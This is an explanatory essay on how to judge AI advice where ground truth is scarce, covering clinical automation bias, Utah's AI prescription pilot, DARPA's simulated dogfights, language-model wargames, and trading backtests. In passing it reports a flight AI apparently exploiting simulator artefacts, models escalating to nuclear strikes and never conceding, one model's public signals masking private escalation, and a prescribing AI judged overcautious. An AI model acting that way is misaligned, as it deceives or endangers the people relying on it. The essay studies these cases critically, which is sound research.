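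Language models can help doctors much more than that, but they can also mislead doctors when they are wrong. Qazi and colleagues ran two randomised trials in Pakistan in 2025, both with doctors trained to use AI. In the first, doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The second, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six cases and let them consult the model's recommendations if they wanted. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the rest, even though their 20 hours of training had covered critically evaluating a model's answers.

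The planted errors were much more frequent than a good model's mistakes would be, so the trial doesn't show that doctors would do better without the model. Together, the two results favour using it, but they also suggest that having a doctor sign off on the model's answers is a weak check.

Experience may not be a dependable defence either. Yu and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that years of practice didn't reliably predict who would benefit from AI. Some radiologists also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave an accurate model's predictions too little weight, so the predictions didn't improve their average performance. A hospital can't assume that its staff trust AI too much, or that they trust it too little.

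### Do doctors lose skill?

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours or less. A doctor who works with AI every day may also get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, provides the best-known evidence of this. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, which in late 2021 began using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The centres were taking part in a trial that used the examination date to decide whether doctors had the AI, so they kept doing some colonoscopies without it.

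In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But the study was observational, and more than the software changed between the two periods. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so the doctors may have been rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, especially during a winter of heavy Covid-19 infection. When doctors did use the AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, even though this kind of software has usually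 raised detection in randomised trials. Rushed doctors or different patients would explain that result better than loss of skill would.

Even if the AI caused the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had built up over more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's highlights and searched less carefully when there weren't any. That habit might disappear after a few weeks of working without the AI. But trainees who have only ever worked with the AI would have no earlier skill to recover.

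AI can also build skill, as it seems to have done for professional Go players, who studied with it and then played without its help. Doctors who use AI at every examination get much less practice working without it.

### How lost skill strengthens the case for deference

If doctors do get worse, a hospital will have good reason, based on its own figures, to let them override the AI less. Suppose an AI answers 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly, its doctors answer 75% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 33 questions in 100, and the AI will be right in 65% of those disagreements. If the doctors' accuracy then falls to 65%, the AI will be right in 75% of disagreements. An audit will correctly find that overrides are wrong more often, even though the AI hasn't improved.

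The hospital might respond by requiring a second signature for every override. Doctors would then disagree less often and get less practice at forming their own opinions, and the next audit would look worse still. Each of the hospital's decisions would be reasonable given the figures it had at the time, but the doctors would be losing their ability to catch the AI's errors. The AI got 15 questions in 100 wrong. At 75% accuracy, doctors would independently have answered about 11 of those 15 correctly, and at 65%, just under 10. If a new version of the AI started making more mistakes, the hospital would have fewer people able to notice.

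Doctors' loss of skill matters because, for most medical AI tools, nobody can yet promise that the tool will always be available and stay clearly better than doctors ever were. A hospital can protect its doctors' skill by scheduling some sessions without AI, as the Polish trial did for other reasons. These sessions take time and may lead to some missed diagnoses, so they are easiest to justify where a drop in skill would be most dangerous.

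### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has a written procedure under which an AI can gain the authority to act without doctors by agreeing with them often enough. In January 2026 the state launched a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but that Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. "We have crossed a threshold," said Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, who compared the waiver to giving a medical licence to something that isn't human. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards like those for doctors.

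The company's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which it describes in the proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors. The study measured agreement on the new complaints that patients bring to urgent care, but it didn't test questions that arise when renewing a blood pressure drug, such as whether the patient's kidneys still work well enough for the dose.

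The state therefore set limits and required a new test on the actual task. The AI may renew only existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days, from a list of about 190 drugs that excludes controlled substances and injections. It has to check the patient's identity, ask about side effects and other medicines, and pass complicated cases to a doctor. Its authority then grows in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
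2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal after the AI has issued it.
3. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement requires the company to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't say how often they must agree before the next phase can begin. A later pilot for psychiatric medicines does set thresholds, which the Utah Department of Commerce gives as more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. By the rule of three, even 1,250 renewals without serious harm would be consistent with a serious harm rate as high as about one in 400.

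Under the agreement, the state also won't discipline a clinician who relies on the AI and whose only part in a renewal is being its named prescriber. Patients can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

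Doctors' organisations objected from the start. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot, which the board had learned about only after it began. Officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was safe because a doctor still reviewed every renewal.

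The state did accept some of the criticism. The May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and adding checks for blood thinners and steroids. It also acknowledged that a patient's full medical record matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets. The AI has mainly what the patient reports and which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. Even so, the memorandum recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It noted that pharmacists can already give emergency refills without seeing a full record, and cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

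The first five months of results came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% to a doctor, who considered it overcautious in 31% of those cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. When the first doctor wanted more information before renewing, a second doctor looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

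The 97% figure is less reassuring than it looks because the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. No second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved, which would include any mistakes made by both the AI and the first doctor. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook a question it had failed to ask. Neither 91% nor 97% would have met the psychiatric pilot's 98% standard, if that standard had applied and the state had measured agreement in the same way.

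A stricter test would have doctors decide some cases before seeing the AI's recommendation, and would include a few renewals known to be unsafe to check whether reviewers stop them. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists approved most of the wrong suggestions they saw. When doctors see the AI's answer first, it is impossible to know from their agreement alone whether they deferred to the AI or judged the case independently.

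About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The pilot has moved more slowly than critics feared. After seven months, Doctronic was still in the first phase, so its AI could not yet renew a prescription without a doctor's approval, and the state had started an independent review of the company's data.

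Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which approval for one narrow use quickly leads to much wider ones. In October 2026 Utah approved three more AI pilots, which cover acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that all three could eventually operate without human review. The acne system, from Nolla Health, is the first in the state to write initial prescriptions, and Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review like Doctronic's. A first prescription requires the AI to decide what is wrong with the patient, which a renewal mostly doesn't, so agreement on renewals is weak evidence of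 how well it will do. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the state has also brought in outside evaluators, who could provide a much better test than Doctronic's own doctors did.

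## Military AI: simulated air combat and wargames

A general who takes an AI's advice in a war will seldom learn what would have happened otherwise, whereas Utah's evaluators can check whether a patient came to harm after a prescription was renewed. Armed forces have long used exercises and games to prepare for war, and they now use them to test AI systems too.

Results from simulated air combat are easier to check than results from wargames. An air force can put software that won simulated dogfights in a real aircraft and see how it flies. Nobody can test a wargame's advice about an international crisis this way, because the crisis never happened and may have had no right answer.

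### Five simulated dogfights

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that fly simulated F-16 fighters. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account. Eight teams entered, and a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat the others. The program then beat an F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, 5–0.

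Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, according to the Aviation Week article *DARPA*. The program, called Falco, had trained on at least 4 billion simulated dogfights. It won mainly with very accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft first closed on each other, and all five fights were over in about ten minutes.

Several features of the simulation affected the result:

- Information. Falco always had exact data on both aircraft. A real fighter has to estimate its opponent's position and movement from imperfect sensors.
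- The gun. Nobody had to fire a bullet and hit anything. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of it, which rewarded the fine control at which Falco excelled.
- Safety rules. In training, US pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or fire from nearly head-on. The simulator had no such limits, and both sides routinely broke them.
- Physical strain. Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and didn't feel the forces of a hard turn, which would have made a real fight more difficult for the pilot.

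Banger thought Falco had exploited habits pilots acquire from the safety rules. The War Zone makes a similar point about head-on gun attacks, which pilots can't practise, but adds that such a shot would be unlikely to hit anyway. The safety rules wouldn't apply in a war, so Falco's willingness to attack head-on might be a real advantage there, but it wouldn't have perfect information or such a forgiving gun. The score combines all of these effects, so we can't tell from it how much of Falco's lead would remain without the unrealistic ones.

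Unlike Falco, Banger could learn during the match. He took the last fight down towards the minimum permitted altitude, where earlier versions of Falco had often lost by flying too low. Heron had fixed that problem, and Falco won again. Five short fights gave Banger little chance to find a less obvious weakness like the one researchers later found in KataGo.

Five wins against one pilot are also too few to measure Falco's advantage. A program with only a 55% chance of winning each fight would win all five about 5% of the time.

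Straight after the match, the programme's manager, Dan Javorsek, warned that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that nobody had considered, according to Verdict. DeMay and colleagues state in their opening summary that AI agents could surpass human experts, but mention "unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information" only in their conclusion.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

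DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme moved from simulators to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that AI agents from four developers flew the aircraft in December 2022, with a safety pilot aboard to take over if necessary. The opponents and weapons were still simulated. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said the team had no major problems but saw "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

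The X-62A made 21 test flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The AI that won in the simulator had not been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, according to the Washington Times (2024). It had won partly by flying dangerously close to its opponent, so it had to be made safe for people to fly near.

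In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot for the first time. DARPA and the Air Force didn't disclose who won, so there was no published result from real flight to compare with the 5–0 result in simulation. Hefron told reporters that the main purpose was to show that such systems could be tested safely, according to Defense One (2024). That was a sensible aim for a first test, and a score would have meant little while both sides were being careful.

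Another set of flights tested a way to limit what an AI pilot can do. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that keeps an aircraft within set safety limits, whatever its pilot tries to do. The software passed all 14 of its tests on the X-62A in September 2024. A human pilot flew these tests and deliberately tried to break the limits in some of them. The approach could also be useful with an AI at the controls, because engineers can check a limit without understanding how the AI chooses its manoeuvres.

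Real flights can leave out difficulties too. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on air combat software, notes that the X-62A flights had not covered real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. The flights had mostly tested whether software could fly a fighter safely and manoeuvre it against a known opponent at close range.

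The programme has since begun to deal with some of these gaps. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI had flown one of a group of standard F-16s fitted with a new autonomy kit, which also automates the aircraft's sensors. A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. The next stage will use these jets to develop AI for fights between several aircraft that are too far apart to see each other, where information is much less complete than it was for Falco. James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in war and whether people could trust it.

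Six years after the 5–0 result, the agency that organised the match still treats the main question as open. Meanwhile, the Air Force has made plans that depend on the answer. Fortune (2024) reported that the Air Force wanted more than 1,000 AI-enabled unmanned warplanes, the first operating by 2028, although the technology wasn't fully developed. Testing can still change what those aircraft are allowed to do, but the 2028 target makes it harder to wait for the results.

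### Experts and language models in a Taiwan crisis

No test flight can settle whether a government should have opened fire in an imaginary crisis. Researchers therefore often compare an AI's choices with those of experts. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, did this with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. (An earlier version of the paper covered 107 experts in 21 teams, so accounts of the study give different numbers.)

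The teams advised the US president during a fictional confrontation near the Taiwan Strait between an American aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions:

1. Each team recommended when US forces could use force, and whether they should use a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had been trained.
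2. The president used the weapon whatever the team had advised, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The team then planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

Three OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game separately. Each wrote out a discussion among six imaginary experts and then chose the team's actions. The second column of the table counts the actions that each model chose about as often as the human experts did, with any difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

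| Players | Actions that matched the experts (of 21) | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first | Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

GPT-3.5 matched the experts most closely by the simple count, but it was also more likely than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon fire automatically. The count gives every action the same weight, so a model could match the experts on gathering intelligence and economic policy, differ from them on starting a war, and still score well.

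With only 48 human teams, even a fairly large difference between a model and the experts could be attributed to chance and counted as a match.

The researchers designed the game to have no best action, so a model that disagreed with the experts wasn't necessarily wrong. The experts' advice didn't change detectably when the AI weapon was inaccurate or its crew poorly trained. There may have been too few teams to detect a change, but if the experts did ignore this information, a model that copied them would ignore it too. GPT-3.5 did respond to the crew's training, and this counted as a difference from the experts.

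Similar choices can also come from very different reasoning. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" among the simulated experts, who made short statements and hardly ever disagreed. Telling a model that everyone on its team was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices. One model wrote all six parts, but a general who read the discussion might think that six people with different views had examined the plan.

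Reasonable instructions could make the models' responses worse. The president's priorities were to protect American lives, then limit damage to the carrier group, then avoid escalation. Including these priorities in the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but not more likely to fire.

All three models are now old, and newer ones would probably write better discussions. Lamparth and colleagues also see a use for such games, since models can play through far more scenarios than experts have time for. That is a good reason to use models to find possibilities that planners have missed, but a much weaker reason to follow a model's recommendation. The researchers advise decision-makers to be cautious about replacing human advisers with models.

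### Nuclear crises between language models

Another way to score an advisor without ground truth is to have it compete in a game with a winner. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

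Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides acted at the same time. Some actions could escalate by accident. The side responsible knew it was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result.

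Nine games had no explicit deadline, and twelve did. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

In 95% of games, at least one side reached tactical nuclear weapons or a higher step on the scale. Some of these may have been threats, because the scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above limited nuclear use. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule escalated actions that GPT-5.2 had chosen. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

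Payne suggests that the models' training may have made concessions unlikely, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. The scoring may be part of the explanation as well. Let a be one side's level of escalation and b the other's. Leaving aside special limits on strategic threats and a bonus for using nuclear weapons against conventional forces, the territory that the first side gains in a turn is roughly:

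gain = c × (a − b), where c is a positive constant

Escalating increases a side's gain whatever the opponent does, but it also destroys forces and raises the risk of accidents. A side wins outright by gaining enough territory, and the models could see the results of previous turns, so they may have learned that escalating is to their advantage.

Winning this game therefore doesn't show that a model would be a good adviser in a real crisis. A president who avoids a war with a small concession may have done very well, but would lose ground in the game. Payne doesn't claim otherwise. He writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and he sees the games as a way to study how models reason, provided researchers compare the models with people.

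GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under deadlines is more useful evidence than the win rates. Its median peak on the escalation scale was 175 (nuclear posturing) in games without a deadline and 900 (above a threat of strategic attack) in games with one. A defence ministry that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it was a cautious adviser, perhaps too cautious. The other models made much the same mistake. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out and predicted a conventional attack, just before GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes.

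This result also warrants caution. A model with an even chance in every game would lose four in a row about 6% of the time, so GPT-5.2's record without deadlines could partly be bad luck. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects. The jump in escalation is harder to explain as luck, but repeating the same scenarios with and without a deadline would better test its cause.

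### What makes a plan valid

Some military tests measure plans instead of wins. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which battle managers and software from several companies worked on simulated problems. The Air Force reported that in one round the best software produced plans up to 90% faster than people, who took about 19 minutes. It also reported that 97% of the software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's plans.

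Validity is harder to measure than speed because nobody carried out the plans against a real enemy. A plan counts as valid only if reviewers approved it or it satisfied rules written in advance, and the percentages don't show who the judges were, what standard they applied or whether they knew which plans came from software.

These details could change what the result means. If, for example, a plan is invalid when it sends an aircraft further than its fuel allows, software that checks fuel automatically will almost never make that mistake, while people in a hurry sometimes will. A high score would then show that the software is good at avoiding such errors, which is valuable, but not that its plans had wise objectives or accounted for the enemy's response.

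The comparison also used the best of several programs. If luck affected the scores, the winner would probably do somewhat worse in a second test. The Air Force could check this by running the same program on new problems, with outside reviewers who didn't know whether a person or a program had written each plan. It could also give people a simple tool that checks their plans for errors. If that raised their score from 48% to nearly 97%, commanders could get most of the benefit without letting software choose the plan.

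### If the enemy doesn't wait

Commanders may feel pressure to follow an AI even when such questions remain unanswered. Javorsek's *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (March 2021), a set of slides for a defence industry conference, presented the 5–0 result as proof that AI outperforms humans in aspects of air combat. He called the human's exact role "debatable", but said it was "not debatable" that "without AI assistance human pilots will lose to AI assisted adversary". Seven months earlier, he had warned that the winning program might have exploited a flaw in the simulator.

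His prediction may well be right, but the match didn't test it. Falco and Banger each flew alone, so neither side was a pilot with AI assistance.

A similar argument applies to commanders. If an enemy acts on AI advice within minutes, without checking it, a general who insists on understanding every recommendation may act too late. On this argument, the general would have to accept advice that nobody on the staff has had time to check.

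AI can speed up real military work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army unit using an AI system called Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US forces also reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. But 20 people can't check as much as 2,000, so a staff that has been cut because of the software may have little choice but to trust it.

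A simple example shows when the argument from competition works. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to check their AI's advice. If only one side checks, it is slower and loses 10 points, while the faster side gains 10. Acting on unchecked advice also carries a 5% risk of losing 100 points in a disaster, an average loss of 5.

| Our average result | Rival checks | Rival doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
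| We check | 0 | −10 |
| We don't check | +5 | −5 |

Whatever the rival does, we do better by not checking. The rival is in the same position, so neither side checks and each loses 5 points on average, although both would have had 0 by checking. If a disaster harms both sides equally, as an accidental war might, each loses 10. Neither side can avoid these losses by acting alone, so rivals have a reason to negotiate limits that both can verify.

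The conclusion changes if unchecked advice is more dangerous. With a 15% risk of disaster, the average loss is 15 points, which is more than the gain from speed, so each side does better by checking the advice, whatever its rival does. The argument therefore depends on how much a few extra minutes are worth and how often the advice is disastrously wrong. A simulator record can provide an estimate of the rate of disastrous errors only for the situations it includes, and it may provide no evidence about the value of the extra minutes.

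Speed also matters much more in some military decisions than in others. A pilot in a dogfight may have a second or two to react. A national security council deciding how to respond to a misfire, as in the Taiwan game, would often have hours, and a slower answer might give the other side time to calm down. The need for speed in a dogfight is therefore a poor reason for the council to stop checking an AI's advice.

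Commanders can also control an advisor without understanding each recommendation. They can test it beforehand on cases like those they expect, give it a narrow task, or put firm limits on what it can do, as the safety software did on the X-62A. These precautions take time before a crisis instead of during it. They won't catch every mistake, but they weaken the claim that commanders must either accept the advice blindly or lose.

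Rejecting a machine's correct output can also be disastrous. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### Experiments on deference to military AI

A few experiments have measured how people use an AI's advice in decisions of this kind. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which civilians flew a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then had to remember whether a particular target was an enemy. After a robot gave its opinion, the participants made a final decision about whether to fire.

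The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants about whether to kill someone, they changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The task was difficult and relied on memory, so many participants were probably unsure of their first answer and had reason to want a second opinion. But they had no evidence that the robot's opinion was any good.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by comparing the shapes of its wings and tail with a guide. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience and knowledge of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this overreliance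 levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make some soldiers trust it more than they should.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country study. The researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer themselves.

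| Changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. This is encouraging, but their military training may not be the reason. They had done much better in the practice rounds (77% correct, compared with 52%), although adjusting for this didn't remove the gap between the groups' error rates. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had made far more people familiar with AI errors. And the cadets were students answering a survey for a little course credit, so the results don't show how they would behave in combat.

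The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than overreliance. That figure is probably misleading, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. They analysed 516 rounds for the cadets, which is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, with AI advice in about 44% of them). The total therefore seems to include many rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already correct and the AI agreed. Those cadets had no reason to change their answers, so counting them as averse to the AI would greatly exaggerate distrust.

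Participants in the experiment were told that some advisors had "undergone extensive testing and training" and that others were still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the advisor was described as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human. The description made almost no difference in the comparison group from the public.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good judgement, since officers should trust a well-tested system more than an untested one. That is generally right, but in this experiment the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so the advisors described as extensively tested were no more accurate than the others. The cadets couldn't have known this and responded sensibly to a claim about testing. Someone who wanted them to accept bad advice could have made the same claim.

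Training individual soldiers to judge advice may also achieve little if their orders leave them no room to do so. Kahn and colleagues warn that an army's standard procedures could require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who made a mistake by following such a procedure wouldn't be showing automation bias, because superiors, who may have seen only the test results, would have made the decision to defer.

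## Trading rules and weather forecasts: two uses of past data

Markets and the weather produce results every day, so investors and forecasters can find out much sooner than generals whether advice was good. Both fields also have long records on which to test a new system. In such a *backtest*, the system "predicts" past events from data available before they happened. Trading strategies that do well in backtests usually disappoint afterwards. AI weather models did well in backtests and have mostly done well in daily use too, although their record on extreme weather is more mixed.

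### The best of 45 worthless strategies

Investors often judge a trading strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, which compares its average return with how much its returns vary:

Sharpe ratio = (μ / σ) × √q

Here μ is the average return above that of a safe asset such as a government bond, σ is the standard deviation of those returns, and q is the number of returns per year. A strategy that beats the safe asset by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a ratio of 1, which most investors would be very happy with.

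A worthless strategy has a true ratio of zero, but luck will move its measured ratio up or down. Over y years, the typical size of this error is about 1/√y, or 0.45 after five years. Someone who tests many strategies and keeps the best one is therefore partly selecting for luck. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the ratio to expect from the best of N independent strategies that are all worthless:

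Expected best ratio ≈ [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))] / √y

Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. With 45 strategies and five years of data, this gives:

(0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40) / √5 ≈ 1

The strategy that performs best on past data looks like an excellent investment, but its expected future return is no better than the safe asset's. With only two years of data, testing seven strategies is enough to produce this result.

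Computers can try far more than 45. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and looked for the best monthly trading rule, varying the day to buy or sell, how long to hold and when to cut losses. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the other combinations gave a less than 1% chance that the rule's true ratio was below zero.

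The failed attempts may also have gone to other people. Bailey and colleagues describe a swindler who emails thousands of investors, telling half that prices will rise and the other half that they will fall. Each month he drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and does the same with the rest. If he starts with 10,240 people, ten of them will get ten correct forecasts in a row. Those ten can check every forecast they received, but they have no way to know about the 10,230 people he dropped.

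### How 888 strategies did afterwards

Quantopian let the public write and backtest trading algorithms on its website. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 of these algorithms, each with at least six months of market data from after its developer had finished it. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a developer had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of the backtest.

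Some of that poor prediction was unavoidable, because six months of returns are a very noisy measure of quality. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 1, knowing them all would explain only about a third of the variation in the ratios measured over six months. The backtests also contained useful information beyond the Sharpe ratio. A machine-learning model that used many features of each backtest, including how much the returns varied, explained 17% of the variation among algorithms it hadn't been trained on.

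Professionals' strategies also did much worse in live trading than in their backtests. A study of 215 strategies that global investment banks had developed and promoted found a median deterioration of 73% once they went live (summarised in Alpha Architect, 2018).

A backtest can also overstate performance even when only one strategy is tested, because the designer usually fits the strategy's settings to past data, and these partly fit the noise. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) leaves out selection among strategies and calculates that, in one typical case, a strategy fitted to ten years of data should keep only about 30% of its Sharpe ratio on new data. Halving the backtest's figure, a common rule of thumb in the industry, would be too generous in that case.

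### Counting the attempts and waiting for new data

The most direct remedy is to report how many strategies were tried. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes several ways to use that number. White's Reality Check, from 2000, tests whether the best strategy beats what luck would produce across the whole set. The *deflated Sharpe ratio* raises the score a strategy must reach as the number of trials grows. The same paper warns that different backtesting programs can give different results for the same strategy, an error that neither method would catch.

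Investors can rarely apply these corrections because sellers almost never disclose their failed trials. Bailey and colleagues suspect that most people who present overfitted backtests believe in them, and a researcher who has spent a year refining one idea may not count each adjustment as another trial.

Researchers can also set aside some data and test only the finished strategy on it. This works only once, because if the strategy fails and the researcher revises and retests it, the reserved data become part of the search for a strategy. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who avoided this problem by presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results on the next six months of prices, which nobody could have seen.

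A live trial has the same advantage but can take decades to give a clear answer. According to *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019), it takes 43 years of data to be 99.9% confident that a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 isn't due to luck, and about 11 years for a ratio of 1. Wiecki wrote that Quantopian required at least six months of new data before using an algorithm and called the number "rather arbitrary". Over six months, a strategy with a true ratio of 1 would do worse than the safe asset about 24% of the time.

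Backtests of language models as traders are also open to leakage, since a model's training data may include prices from after the simulated trades. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended such tests to two decades and more than 100 shares. The advantages reported in earlier studies shrank considerably. The models were too cautious when markets rose and took too much risk when they fell.

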